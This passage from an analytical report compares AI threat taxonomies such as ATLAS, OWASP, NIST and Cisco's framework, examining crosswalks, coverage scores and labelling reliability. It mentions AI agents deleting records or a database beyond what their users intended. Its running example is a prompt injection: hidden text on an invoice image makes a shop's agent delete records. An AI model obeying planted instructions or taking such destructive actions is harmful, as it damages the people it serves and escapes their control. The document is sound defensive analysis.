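Cisco has a separate list of 14 MCP threats, which Chang and colleagues sort into four groups: misleading the model into harmful tool calls, replacing or corrupting tools, accessing data, and running malicious code. Cisco's main framework also lists the "rug pull" under supply-chain compromise, whereas NSFOCUS puts its equivalent, the "carpet-bombing scam", under application and behaviour.

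NSFOCUS's five entries therefore don't show that it covers MCP better than ATLAS does, but they are more useful to a tester, who needs different tests for encoded text and for descriptions that change after approval. ATLAS's broader technique will probably last longer, because it would still apply if another protocol replaced MCP.

### Attacks and accidents

Suppose instead that the invoice had no hidden text, but an honest supplier had written "replaces all earlier invoices" on it and the agent had deleted the earlier ones. The shop would still have lost records, but most of the labels, including all of NIST's and ATLAS's, would no longer fit because they require an attacker. OWASP's Excessive Agency and Tool Misuse would still apply, as they do when the refund assistant pays £400 by mistake.

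The objectives in Cisco's framework are attackers' goals, but Chang and colleagues say that harmful content can also occur without an attack. If the agent invented a payment date, the shop could record it under Hallucinations / Misinformation. A mistaken deletion isn't content, so it has no obvious place. The nearest entry is probably Insufficient Access Controls, which describes the weakness that allowed the deletion but not the mistake itself.

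When the shop discovers the loss, it may not know whether there was an attacker, because someone checking the invoice could miss the pale text. The shop could record Excessive Agency immediately, because the tool's permissions are easy to check, and add Prompt Injection if an investigator later found the instruction. If it used only ATLAS, it would have to assume an attacker or leave the incident unclassified until it had more evidence.

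### One label or a chain

In ATLAS, an analyst would normally record all four techniques in the table, in order. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) recommends planning simulated attacks as the same kind of sequence. In its example, the attacker plants instructions in documents that the agent retrieves, uses a jailbreak to make the agent do more, and then misuses a tool to reach a database. It recommends taking the surrounding steps, such as using stolen passwords, from ATT&CK. If the fraudster had broken into a real supplier's email account to send his invoice, the analyst would record that step with an ATT&CK technique.

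An analyst can also apply several OWASP entries to one incident, but the lists don't record the order of events. The labels "Prompt Injection" and "Excessive Agency" don't show that the excessive permissions existed long before the invoice arrived. Some incident forms may allow only one category. One clerk might choose the injection and another the permissions, and the shop's statistics would then depend on who filled in the form.

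The difference also affects totals. A hundred attacks like this one would produce 100 entries in a database that allows one label per incident, but 400 technique observations in ATLAS. Anthropic's study of banned accounts, for example, recorded about 17 observations per account.

Cisco's framework links each technique to a single objective. Chang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, because a technique can serve several objectives or be one step in a longer attack. In their example, a prompt injection involving several agents falls under Goal Hijacking but can also enable data theft and privilege escalation. A manager worried only about theft might therefore test just the techniques under Data Privacy Violations and miss the injection that would probably start the theft.

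### Names and codes that change

A label can also become misleading when an organisation revises its taxonomy. *AI Security at Cisco and Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, a conference presentation (Chang, 2026), still uses "LLM Plugin Compromise", MITRE's old name for *AI Agent Tool Invocation*. In the shop's case, the old name would suggest that someone had broken into the file tool. The current name covers an attacker's use of any tool the agent can reach, which is how the attacker used the file tool.

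The presentation also uses OWASP agent codes that begin with AAI, although the list OWASP published in December 2025 uses ASI. The numbers differ too, so AAI009 covers supply-chain attacks, which are ASI04 in the published list, while ASI09 covers misplaced human trust in agents.

Cisco has changed what it means by "Privacy Attacks". In its *AI Security and Safety Taxonomy*, the predecessor of the current framework, the term covers attempts to extract sensitive information from a model or its data, including theft of the model itself. In the current framework, it is a category of harmful content that exposes personal, health or payment-card details. A company that compared its "privacy attacks" from before and after the change would be comparing different things.

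Organisations also use the same word to mean different things. OWASP's category of tool misuse covers the invoice attack because the agent used a legitimate tool harmfully, but NIST's definition of misuse doesn't, because the fraudster wasn't trying to get round the owner's restrictions on the model's output. Cisco has an objective called System Misuse / Malicious Application, which includes generating spam and scams. A search for "misuse" across all three would return incidents with little in common.

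A company can avoid some of this confusion by recording the edition next to each label. Keeping a plain description of the event would also help someone reclassify it when the labels change.

### Cisco's attempt to combine security and safety

Cisco launched its Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework on 16 December 2025. It is meant to cover both attacks on AI systems and the harmful content those systems produce in one taxonomy. Amy Chang, who leads Cisco's AI security research, said her team found the existing frameworks "insufficient", according to Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025).

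Chang and colleagues define AI security as ensuring accountability and protecting AI systems from unauthorised use, attacks on availability and loss of integrity. They define AI safety as helping to ensure that the systems behave ethically, reliably, fairly, transparently and in line with human values. The taxonomy has four levels, shown here with the invoice example.

| Level | Number of entries | The invoice attack |
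|---|---|---|
| Objective: what the attacker wants | 19 | Goal Hijacking |
| Technique: how he goes about it | 40 | Multi-Modal Injection and Manipulation |
| Subtechnique: the particular variant | 112 | Image-Text Injection |
| Procedure: the exact steps and tools | Not listed | Pale text of a certain size and colour under the total |

Chang and colleagues don't list procedures because there are too many and they change too quickly. Cisco's *The New Baseline for AI Security* explains that executives can work with the objectives, security managers with the techniques, and engineers with the subtechniques.

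Harmful content is one of the 19 objectives. It has a single technique and 25 subtechniques, one for each type of content, such as hate speech, malware or unauthorised medical advice. These make up more than a fifth of all the subtechniques.

The main advantage is that a tester can link an attack to its result. Chang and colleagues suggest testing whether different jailbreaks can produce each type of harmful content, which gives 125 combinations of five jailbreak subtechniques and 25 types of content. If the fraudster's invoice had made the agent send an abusive reply to another supplier, the shop could record both Image-Text Injection and Harassment without a second taxonomy.

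Cisco's framework is less helpful for classifying the deleted records. It has an entry for stealing data through an agent's tools but none for destroying it. The entries under its Availability Abuse objective cover exhausted computing power, flooded memory, denial of service, stalled decisions and inflated costs, but not deleted data. The older ATLAS describes this outcome better, although Chang and colleagues call their framework "the most comprehensive AI threat taxonomy to date".

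### Images and agents in the framework

Cisco puts image and audio attacks in two main places. Under the Goal Hijacking objective, Multi-Modal Injection and Manipulation has separate entries for text in images, altered images, audio commands and text laid over video. A separate objective, Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks, covers attacks that depend on a combination of inputs, such as inputs that contradict each other or an instruction split between them.

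Image-Text Injection clearly covers an image that contains the whole instruction, but NSFOCUS's single entry does not. If the fraudster had put half the instruction in the email and half in the image, the attack would come under Fusion Payload Split. On harmful content, Chang and colleagues point out that hateful text inside an image is harder to detect than the same words in a message.

Agent attacks appear under many objectives. An attacker might add a rogue agent to a group, imitate a trusted agent, plant a false memory or gain permissions when one agent delegates work to another. Chang and colleagues promised to publish a separate agent taxonomy soon after their report. *The New Baseline for AI Security* lists 17 types of threat in communication between agents, along with 14 for MCP and 22 for the supply chain.

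### Is Cisco's criticism of the other taxonomies fair?

Chang and colleagues compared the frameworks on seven points and marked ATLAS "No" on four: content safety, attacks involving several agents or tools, multimodal attacks, and integration of all these subjects.

Cisco's rating of ATLAS for agents and tools was too harsh when published, because MITRE had added its first agent techniques three months earlier. A rating of "partial" would have been fairer, since analysts still disagree about how well ATLAS covers attacks that spread between agents.

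The multimodal rating is also doubtful. MITRE created the Prompt Infiltration entry in October 2025, although it may have added the sentence about images and invoices later. But ATLAS has long included attacks on systems that process images. In one of its case studies, from 2020, two people in China used a hijacked camera to fool a tax office's facial recognition system, then sent false invoices through the tax system and collected $77 million. Chang and colleagues count attacks on image classifiers as part of their own multimodal coverage, so such attacks should count for ATLAS too. They rated NIST "Partial" for multimodal coverage, although neither of its indexes has an entry for images or sound.

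The rating for content safety is easier to defend, because ATLAS has no list of harmful content, but it does have an entry for external harms, such as damage to reputation or to users. Cisco's earlier taxonomy linked hate speech and harassment to that entry, so an analyst could record the harm in ATLAS but not the type of content that caused it.

Chang and colleagues also object that ATLAS relies on documented attacks and doesn't prescribe controls or governance. ATLAS has no governance rules, but it lists mitigations. Its reliance on evidence is partly a strength, because MITRE's maturity labels show whether anyone has used a technique in a real attack. Cisco includes threats that researchers consider feasible but nobody has seen in use, and the list in its report doesn't identify them.

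Chang and colleagues criticize NIST and OWASP mostly for their scope. They think NIST's guidance lacks the detail that security staff need for daily work, and that OWASP's lists are too narrow and include too little about how attacks unfold. A list of ten risks has to leave things out, but a developer with a week before launch may prefer ten entries to 112.

### Overlap and upkeep

The framework gains much of its breadth by letting categories overlap. At least four subtechniques could describe the hidden line on the invoice. Besides Image-Text Injection, an analyst could choose the obfuscated form of indirect prompt injection because the text was hard to see, Goal Manipulation because it changed the agent's task, or Corrupted Third-Party Data because the invoice came from outside.

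Cisco's objectives overlap because some of them aren't goals. Jailbreak is a method, Supply Chain Compromise is a route, and Multi-Modal / Cross-Modal Risks describes the type of input. The fraudster wanted to destroy evidence, and hijacking a goal and using an image were means to that end. Cisco set out to separate the reason for an attack from its method, but its top level mixes the two, much as the different taxonomies do.

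In an example from Chang's presentation, Cisco's scanner finds a malicious instruction in an MCP tool's description and labels it Tool Poisoning, with supply-chain compromise as the objective. The framework's published list puts Tool Poisoning under a different objective, Action-Space and Integration Abuse.

The codes are inconsistent as well. In the main text of the December 2025 report, AITech-1.3 is Multi-Agent Prompt Injection, but in the appendix it is Goal Manipulation. OB-005 is System Manipulation in one place and Persistence in the other. In Chang's presentation, 9.1.3 means both obfuscated code and unauthorised network access. The report's appendix also lists 111 subtechniques, one too few, probably because Model Inversion has a subtechnique's number but a technique's prefix. Each error is minor on its own, but an automated system that relies on the codes could misclassify incidents.

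Keeping the framework current will take a lot of work. On the taxonomy's web page, *Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework*, Cisco promises regular updates and links to standards from MITRE, NIST and OWASP. MITRE now updates ATLAS every month, and OWASP reordered its language-model list in August 2026, so Cisco has to revise those links even when its own entries stay the same. Cisco's previous taxonomy used codes from an OWASP list published in November 2024, so that version was at most 13 months old when Cisco replaced it.

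There appears to be no independent assessment of the framework. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* places "Cisco A2A" in the lower tier of the 16 frameworks it scored, but that name seems to refer to Cisco's material on communication between agents, not the full taxonomy. Chang, Anderson and colleagues announced that AIUC-1, a standard for companies that use AI, would put the framework into practice. That is evidence of adoption, but Cisco contributes to the standard and builds the taxonomy into security products it sells. A more useful test would be to have several analysts outside Cisco classify the same incidents and see how often they chose the same subtechnique.

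## How far can mappings and coverage scores be trusted?

Suppose the shop's security supplier reports incidents under ATLAS, but its insurer wants OWASP categories. Someone has to decide which entries correspond and record them in a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one taxonomy to those of another. A coverage score is the share of a chosen list of threats that a framework addresses, as judged by the scorer. Both depend on judgements that aren't visible in the finished table or percentage.

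### Many entries to many

In a crosswalk between taxonomies, a category rarely has exactly one counterpart. Kiribuchi and colleagues mapped their eleven types of attack to NIST's 2025 taxonomy and to ATLAS. Their single type for prompt injection matches six NIST entries and four ATLAS techniques. NIST's one entry for reconstructing training data matches three of their subtypes, so the relation is many-to-many.

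Incident counts are therefore hard to convert accurately between the two schemes. If the supplier had recorded 60 prompt injections under the Japanese scheme, it would have to reread the reports to divide them among NIST's six entries. Adding up six NIST counts to get one Japanese total would be easier, but it would count an incident twice if an analyst had filed it under two entries.

It is also unsafe to chain matches together, as three categories show:

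- *A* is NIST's Evasion, in which an attacker alters an input so that a model gives the wrong answer.
- *B* is ATLAS's Craft Adversarial Data, in which an attacker prepares an input that will make a model misbehave.
- *C* is the energy-latency attack in the Japanese guide, in which an input makes a model use far more time and power than usual.

Kiribuchi and colleagues match evasion and energy-latency attacks to the same category, because the attacker has to craft an input for either one. But two attacks that match the same category don't necessarily match each other. A spam email reworded to get past a filter doesn't slow the filter down, and a message that keeps a chatbot busy for an hour needn't produce a wrong answer.

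Here, categories A and C both overlap with B, which doesn't show that they overlap with each other. Inferring a match between A and C from their matches with B would be safe if "matches" meant that two categories contained exactly the same attacks, or if A lay wholly inside B and B wholly inside C. A crosswalk is more useful if it labels each match as equal, narrower, broader or overlapping, because readers can work out which matches can be chained.

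### OWASP's appendix

Each entry in the 2025 edition of OWASP's language-model list had its own links to other frameworks. Invicti reports that the 2026 edition replaces these links with one appendix, which maps all ten risks to a specific version of each of nine frameworks. The frameworks contain different kinds of entries.

| Main content | Frameworks |
|---|---|
| Attackers' methods | MITRE ATLAS, MITRE ATT&CK |
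| Software weaknesses | MITRE CWE |
| Risks | OWASP's agentic Top 10, OWASP's GenAI Data Security, NIST AI 600-1 |
| Controls and management practices | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix |
| Severity scoring | OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System |

SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* describes the nine as external, but three of them are OWASP's own. A close match between two OWASP lists is weak evidence that either has identified the right risks.

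A match also means something different in each row. An attacker might use an ATLAS technique to carry out a prompt injection, a weakness in CWE might make the attack possible, and a control in the Alliance's matrix might limit the damage. These links are useful, but they don't show that the control works against the technique. The nine frameworks form 36 pairs, and an analyst who used OWASP's list to link any pair would face the chaining problem.

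Some codes change meaning between editions, as OWASP's LLM06 did. Fixing, or "pinning", the framework versions solves this problem because readers can look up the same text that OWASP used. Invicti says this keeps the references from drifting when the frameworks change.

The mapping still goes out of date. MITRE released version 20 of ATT&CK ten weeks after OWASP published its list, so the appendix can't reflect that version. A company that uses the latest ATT&CK has to check for itself whether the matches still hold. Pinning the version also doesn't show whether a match was right in the first place.

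Larger crosswalks take more upkeep. OWASP's appendix covers 90 combinations of risk and framework. OWASP's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026), a separate resource published in September, maps 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks, for a total of 1,275 combinations. When one framework changes, someone has to recheck up to 51 combinations.

OWASP suggests using this crosswalk to find gaps in coverage, but the four lists probably overlap, so counting rows can overstate coverage. For example, OWASP's language-model list includes Prompt Injection, and its agentic list includes Agent Goal Hijack. One control against injected instructions could help with both, and a company that counted rows would think it had closed two separate gaps.

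### Sixteen frameworks and 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (March 2026) scores 16 frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems, an unusually large coverage comparison.

The researchers first wrote an 86-chapter technical description of such systems, then used a generative AI model to generate about 1,700 proposed threats from it. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI reviewed the proposals, and the researchers revised or removed those that were redundant, wrongly described or irrelevant. The final list has 193 main items, many of which group several narrower threats.

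How the threats were selected affected the scores. The prompts required the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single systems, to avoid repeating what NIST had covered in AI 100-2 and other publications. But one of the 16 frameworks was NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the researchers assessed together with AI 100-2, so it lost credit for some of the subjects it covers best.

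The researchers gave each framework a score for every item:

- *1* means minimal guidance.
- *2* means moderate, indirect coverage.
- *3* means a direct and specific mitigation.

They write that "we" did the scoring, but their account of the method doesn't say how many people took part, whether a model helped or how often the scorers agreed. Coverage is the share of items with a score of at least 2:

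coverage = (items scored 2 + items scored 3) ÷ 193

One of the frameworks is a toolkit for generative AI from the US Defense Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO). It scored 2 on 111 items and 3 on nine, so its coverage is 120 ÷ 193, or 62.2%.

The next table compares this measure with a stricter one that counts only scores of 3. The strict figures for OWASP and ATLAS come directly from the study, and the others are calculated by subtraction from its totals.

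| Framework | Score of 2 or 3 | Score of 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic guidance | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| CDAO toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA-SHIELD, by two researchers at Amazon Web Services | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| Framework from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency | 50.8% | 1.0% |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 48.7% | 5.2% |
| Accountability framework from the US Government Accountability Office | 40.9% | 0% |

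OWASP covers the most items at either threshold, but the order below it changes. The CDAO toolkit covers 18 more items than ATLAS if moderate guidance counts, but 10 fewer if only strong guidance does.

Under the lower threshold, frameworks get a lot of credit for general advice. The researchers say the Government Accountability Office's 2021 framework contains no specific technical controls, yet it "covers" 79 of the 193 threats because advice such as keeping records and assigning responsibility has some bearing on many of them. ENISA's framework scores within two percentage points of ATLAS, although the researchers found no guidance in it on prompt injection. The lower threshold might be reasonable for a manager writing a general policy, but an engineer who has to stop a poisoned tool would do better with the strict one.

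The researchers also combine two measures into a maturity score, with 60% of the weight on a framework's average score and 40% on its coverage. This looks like a compromise between breadth and depth, but the average already includes coverage. Every item contributes one point, plus another if it scores at least 2 and another if it scores 3. After the researchers rescale the average to run from 0 to 1, the formula simplifies to:

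maturity = 0.7 × coverage + 0.3 × share of items scored 3

The combined score therefore gives results close to those of the lower threshold. The CDAO toolkit comes second with 0.449, while ATLAS would get about 0.40. ATLAS would move ahead of the toolkit only if strong guidance had more than 64% of the weight.

The comparison also uses material of different ages and lengths. The study describes ATLAS as of spring 2025, when it had 14 tactics and MITRE had not yet added its first agent techniques, which came that September. If the researchers scored that edition, ATLAS's score of 52.8% is a poor guide to the current edition's coverage. For OWASP, they used a suite of five documents, including the agentic Top 10 from December 2025, so OWASP's higher score may partly reflect newer and longer material.

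Each item counts equally, so a category gains weight when researchers split it into more items. Injection has seven items, or 3.6% of the total, while data leakage, non-determinism (an agent behaving differently on the same input) and trust exploitation have 34 each. One of the five items that no framework covers, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all, and it is hard to see how a framework could offer a specific remedy for it.

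Some of the study's statements contradict its figures. According to the abstract, no framework covers a majority of any category, but OWASP covers 65.3% of the whole list, so it must cover more than half of at least one category. The study also describes the CDAO toolkit's moderate coverage as the broadest, at 57.5%, although the figure later given for ATFAA-SHIELD is 59.1%. Neither mistake changes the percentages in the table, but both are reasons to wait for someone else to repeat the scoring.

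### How the reference list changes the score

A single taxonomy can have several coverage scores. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), from a team at the Chinese company Ant Group, introduces a taxonomy of 185 narrow risk variants for a guardrail, a filter that checks messages to and from an agent. The team compared these variants with three OWASP lists.

| OWASP list | Entries covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
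| Top 10 for LLM Applications (2025 edition) | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Agentic AI Threats and Mitigations | 8 of 17 | 47% |
| Top 10 for Agentic Applications | 6 of 10 | 60% |

The same taxonomy covers less of the agentic lists because the filter examines only one message at a time, so the team left out threats that spread between agents, as well as governance and system design. This scope is sensible for such a filter, but a buyer who saw only the 80% figure could easily expect too much. The comparison is also not an independent check, because the team drew on the same three OWASP documents to build the taxonomy.

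Coverage scores also depend on the edition of the reference list. OWASP's longer agentic list had 15 threats in its first version and 17 after revision. If the revision only added two threats, the taxonomy covers between 6 (40%) and 8 (53%) of the original 15, depending on how many of the new threats are among the eight it covers.

ATLAS has gaps of its own when the reference list comes from elsewhere. Kiribuchi and colleagues could not find five of their attacks in the edition they used:

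- *Attribute inference:* working out an unknown fact about a person from a model trained on that person's data.
- *Property inference:* working out a general fact about the training data, such as the proportion of women in it.
- *Prompt stealing:* reconstructing someone's prompt from the model's output.
- *Adversarial fine-tuning:* giving a model further training to make it behave harmfully.
- *Rowhammer:* accessing a memory chip so rapidly that data in neighbouring cells changes.

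Whether a matrix covers an attack can depend on the matching rule. Kiribuchi and colleagues match Rowhammer to NIST's Model Extraction because an attacker can use it to help steal a model. They don't match it to ATLAS's entry for extracting a model, probably because ATLAS places that entry under theft through a model's programming interface, whereas Rowhammer attacks the hardware. Under a looser rule based only on what the attacker obtains, ATLAS would cover Rowhammer.

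The reverse comparison would show gaps in the Japanese guide, since none of its eleven types specifically covers poisoned tools or an agent's memory.

The choice of events to count can also reverse a coverage ranking. ATLAS has entries for all three parts of the attack on the shop's invoice agent (the instruction in the image, the use of the file tool and the lost records), while OWASP's agentic list has entries for two. OWASP's list also has entries for three accidents: the mistaken £400 refund, the records deleted because of an honest supplier's note, and the database deleted by Replit's agent. ATLAS has none for these because its definitions require an attacker. If the accidents are counted too, OWASP covers five of the six events and ATLAS covers three.

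### Do people choose the same labels?

Mappings and scores are only reliable if different people would produce similar ones. The usual measure of agreement between two people is Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents into "prompt injection" and "other". Each labels 70 as prompt injection, and they agree on 80. If each had assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would have agreed on about 58%, because 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Kappa is therefore (0.80 − 0.58) ÷ (1 − 0.58), or about 0.52. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

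*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (2024), the study closest to threat taxonomies, proposes a taxonomy of AI security incidents. Three of the researchers used it to tag five incidents, and their agreement on a similar index averaged 0.71, ranging from 0.65 to 0.78. Agreement with the human coders was lower, at around 0.55, in a further test on the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports. Five incidents are too few for a firm conclusion, and the three researchers had helped design the taxonomy, so outsiders might agree less often.

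People can agree much more closely when they have few categories and detailed rules. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) used four categories, based on cause, for failures in services that run AI models. Two people first labelled a pilot sample, settled their disagreements and rewrote the rulebook. A later check of 31 incidents gave a kappa of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

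Categories within one taxonomy can differ greatly in reliability, and an overall average can hide a weak one. In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three people independently classified 536 failures in multi-agent systems. All three chose the same step as the point of failure in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. But for the category covering repeated or stalled progress, agreement was low (kappa 0.374). It was hard to tell where that category began, so the researchers wrote an explicit rule for it.

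Even perfect agreement between raters can be weak evidence of reliability. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026), on failures in how people measure AI systems, reports a kappa of 1.00 between its author and an engineer at Meta, who agreed on all 20 incidents. Two raters who disagree on 14% of incidents in the long run would still have about a 5% chance of agreeing on 20 in a row. Two of the incidents involved legal advice or citations that a model had invented. These fit one class by mechanism and another by legal liability, and both raters classified them by liability. Analysts using threat taxonomies face the same choice between classifying by method and by outcome.

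Models can also do the labelling. For *The Quiet Path from Seemingly Minor Design Errors to Workplace AI Incidents* (2026), two researchers identified the work tasks involved in 100 incidents, agreeing with each other at a kappa of 0.89. A language model's agreement with their joint answers was 0.76, and rose to 0.97 after they refined its instructions. They measured that improvement on the same 100 incidents, so 0.97 probably overstates how well the model would do on new ones.

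None of these five studies tested ATLAS, OWASP's lists or NSFOCUS's matrix. ATLAS has more than 100 techniques, while the study of service failures used only four causes, so analysts would probably agree less often when classifying with ATLAS unless they had a detailed rulebook.

*Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.20 between experts' ranking of risks and a ranking based on incidents. Because this figure compares rankings, it doesn't show whether two analysts would give the same incident the same label.

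### What a sound comparison states

A reader can't judge a coverage score without knowing who chose the reference list and what they left out. The comparison should also state five other things, which the shop could record as follows for its six events:

- *Versions:* ATLAS 2026.07 and OWASP's agentic list of December 2025.
- *Unit:* one technique in ATLAS against one entry in OWASP's list, using a single publication from each organisation.
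- *Matching rule:* an entry counts only if its definition fits the event itself, including any requirement for an attacker. A weakness that made the event possible is not enough.
- *Threshold:* a full match counts as one and a partial match as zero, with the partial matches listed separately.
- *Raters:* two people who did not help to write either taxonomy, with their agreement measured before they discuss their answers. If a model did some of the labelling, the shop should name it and test it on incidents that nobody used to refine its instructions.

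Publishing the score for every item also helps, because readers can then apply their own threshold and remove threats that don't concern them. For example, an organization with a single agent could drop every item about messages between agents and recalculate the result.

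## Has the threat moved, or only the lists?

A coverage score shows which threats a taxonomy includes, but not which of them are causing harm. The claim that AI threats have moved to agents and images could mean any of three things, each of which needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomies have added agent and multimodal entries | Two editions of the same taxonomy | Clear, for example from NSFOCUS's 14 added risks |
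| Attacks of these kinds are possible | One successful attack on a realistic system | Clear, from EchoLeak and the image attack on a real OpenClaw agent |
| Such attacks now cause more harm than they used to | Counts of harmful incidents from at least two periods, using the same definitions | Thin |

Even good incident counts would need to be compared with the number of systems in use. Suppose 1,000 shops run agents one year and 10,000 the next, while harmful incidents rise from 20 to 100. The total has grown fivefold, which matters to the police and insurers. But the rate has halved, from 2 incidents per 100 shops to 1, which matters more to a shop deciding whether to install an agent.

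### What OWASP counted

For the 2026 edition of its language-model list, OWASP checked the practitioners' vote against 7,714 incident records. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, told ReversingLabs, a software-security company, that the records came from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. The project built classifiers to assign each record to a category, and 6,639 of the records, or 86%, had enough detail to classify. Wilson said this was the first time in three years that the project had enough data to influence its decisions.

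The 1,075 unsorted records left out could affect the ranking. The other 6,639 average about 664 per category across ten categories, so the unsorted group is larger than an average category. It may also contain more than its share of prompt injections, because an investigator has to find the instruction that the model followed to identify one, and a short report may record only that a chatbot leaked data.

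Classifier errors could matter just as much. If the programs mislabelled 10% of the sorted records, that would again be about 664 incidents. Random errors would have a limited effect on the ranking, but a consistent error, such as filing every leak under Sensitive Information Disclosure, could push another entry out of the top ten. Neither ReversingLabs nor Invicti gives an error rate in its account of the method.

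The word "incident" is also used loosely, since a vulnerability database records flaws in products whether or not anyone has exploited them. EchoLeak, for example, has such a record but no known victims. Such records are good evidence that an attack is possible, but weak evidence that it is causing harm.

OWASP's leaders describe the data as one noisy year, according to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026). A single year can't show a trend. Excessive Agency rose from sixth place to third, but the earlier ranking used only a vote and the later one adjusted the vote for incidents, so the rise does not mean that incidents increased. OWASP could begin to measure a trend by running the same classifiers on each year's records separately.

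### How the weighting worked

The vote carried 75% of the weight and the incidents 25%. OWASP's leaders kept the incident share low because they did not want one year's data to outweigh the judgement of people who work on these systems. Help Net Security reports that the incident share was still enough to move an entry by a tier where the incidents differed sharply from the vote.

Ranked by incidents alone, Prompt Injection would have fallen outside the top ten. Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the top by incidents but near the bottom in the vote, a difference Invicti calls the widest gap in the list. The votes and incident data matched on Sensitive Information Disclosure, and both supported the rise of Excessive Agency.

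A calculation with partly invented ranks shows how much the choice of method matters. It assumes that OWASP simply averaged the two ranks, that Prompt Injection ranked 11th in the incidents, and that the other two entries had the ranks shown.

| Entry | Rank in the vote | Rank in the incidents | 0.75 × vote + 0.25 × incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive Information Disclosure | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Prompt Injection | 1 | 11 | 3.5 |
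| Misinformation | 9 | 3 | 7.5 |

Averaging the ranks puts Misinformation about where OWASP put it, in seventh place. But it also puts Sensitive Information Disclosure first, whereas OWASP kept Prompt Injection there. OWASP may have averaged scores instead, which would give more weight to a large lead in the vote. It may also have allowed for the low number of recorded injections. Invicti says that OWASP's explanation for that low number is the main reason Prompt Injection stayed first, so the ranking depends partly on whether the explanation is right.

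The robustness analysis of the same list found only weak agreement between the two rankings overall. Advait Patel, a security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, thinks some disagreement is natural because practitioners vote based on what worries them, while the incidents reflect what has gone wrong. Voters may also be thinking about rare but ruinous attacks, or attacks they expect next year, so a risk's low ranking in the incidents doesn't by itself show that they were mistaken.

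### Do defences explain the missing injections?

OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which companies work so hard to block prompt injection that few clean, successful attacks reach a public database. By this explanation, the count understates the risk.

Strong defences may have kept the number of successful attacks low, just as a town that spends heavily on flood barriers records few floods. That would be no reason to remove the defences. To show that this has happened, OWASP would need to compare well-defended companies with poorly defended ones, or count blocked attempts, because the number of successful attacks could also be low if few attackers tried.

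Some comments from OWASP's own people and readers also count against the explanation. Wilson told ReversingLabs that the community once thought enough care could largely prevent prompt injection, as it can SQL injection, and that this proved false. He added that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them. If so, defences inside the model probably don't explain a low count. Invicti accepts the defence effect but describes injection through images, audio and video as mostly undefended, so defences can't explain a shortage of recorded attacks by those routes.

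Tests on current models support the same conclusion, since revised attacks often succeeded in *BrowseSafe++*. Limits outside the model could still prevent the harm. If the shop's payment system refuses the fraudster's £400 refund, the injection has worked on the model but there is no loss to report. This kind of defence effect is more plausible, but it requires many companies to have such limits already.

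Citadelo (2026), in *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, goes further than OWASP and says that attackers are exploiting prompt injection in live systems less and less often. OWASP's data can't support this, because showing a decline requires two measurements and OWASP has published only one.

### Other reasons for the low count

Criminals may have made few attempts, since a thief who can buy stolen passwords or send an ordinary phishing email has little reason to learn how to manipulate a company's chatbot. If so, the low count would be accurate for the past year but a poor guide to the next, because attempts could increase quickly once agents control more money.

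Under-reporting is another likely cause, but it can explain the low rank of injections only if it affects them more than other incidents. There are good reasons to think it does, because a customer who gets a false answer can notice the error, complain and perhaps sue, while a company whose agent has sent data out in a normal-looking email may never find out. If the company does find out, it may prefer to fix the problem quietly.

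Few laws would force a shop that loses money through an AI assistant to publish the details. Constantin (2026), in *The hardest AI security problems now live in what an agent is permitted to do*, points out that Europe's newest reporting duty, which began on 11 September 2026, doesn't cover a shop that merely uses the assistant. The duty comes from the EU's Cyber Resilience Act and requires manufacturers of digital products to report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. It also began after OWASP had published its list, so it could not have affected these figures.

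The choice of databases probably matters too. Vulnerability databases work best for a flaw in a particular version of a product, which the maker can fix. A model's tendency to follow instructions in its input is harder to record this way because it affects almost every product and has no complete fix. If a malicious email makes an assistant run a harmful command, the database entry may describe the code that ran the command without checking it. A classifier could reasonably label that entry Improper Output Handling.

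A database of AI harms has a different bias. It tends to collect events that people noticed and reported, such as a chatbot giving dangerous advice. This would help explain why Misinformation ranked so high, since a false answer is rarely a software flaw. Both kinds of database may undercount Prompt Injection, because it is too general for one and too hard to see for the other. OWASP could check this by publishing a separate ranking for each source. If Prompt Injection ranked low in both for the same reason, or Misinformation ranked high in only one, readers would know how much the mix of sources had affected the result.

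### Causes filed under their results

OWASP's list mixes causes and results, so an injection can also go uncounted when it is recorded under its result. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes a diagram in the 2026 edition that arranges the ten risks in three rings. An attack enters through the outer ring, worsens in the middle one and does its damage at the centre.

| Role in an attack | Entries |
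|---|---|
| Entry point | Prompt Injection, Supply Chain, Data and Model Poisoning |
| Amplifier | Excessive Agency, Hidden Context Exposure, Vector and Embedding Weaknesses, Improper Output Handling |
| Impact | Sensitive Information Disclosure, Unbounded Consumption, Misinformation |

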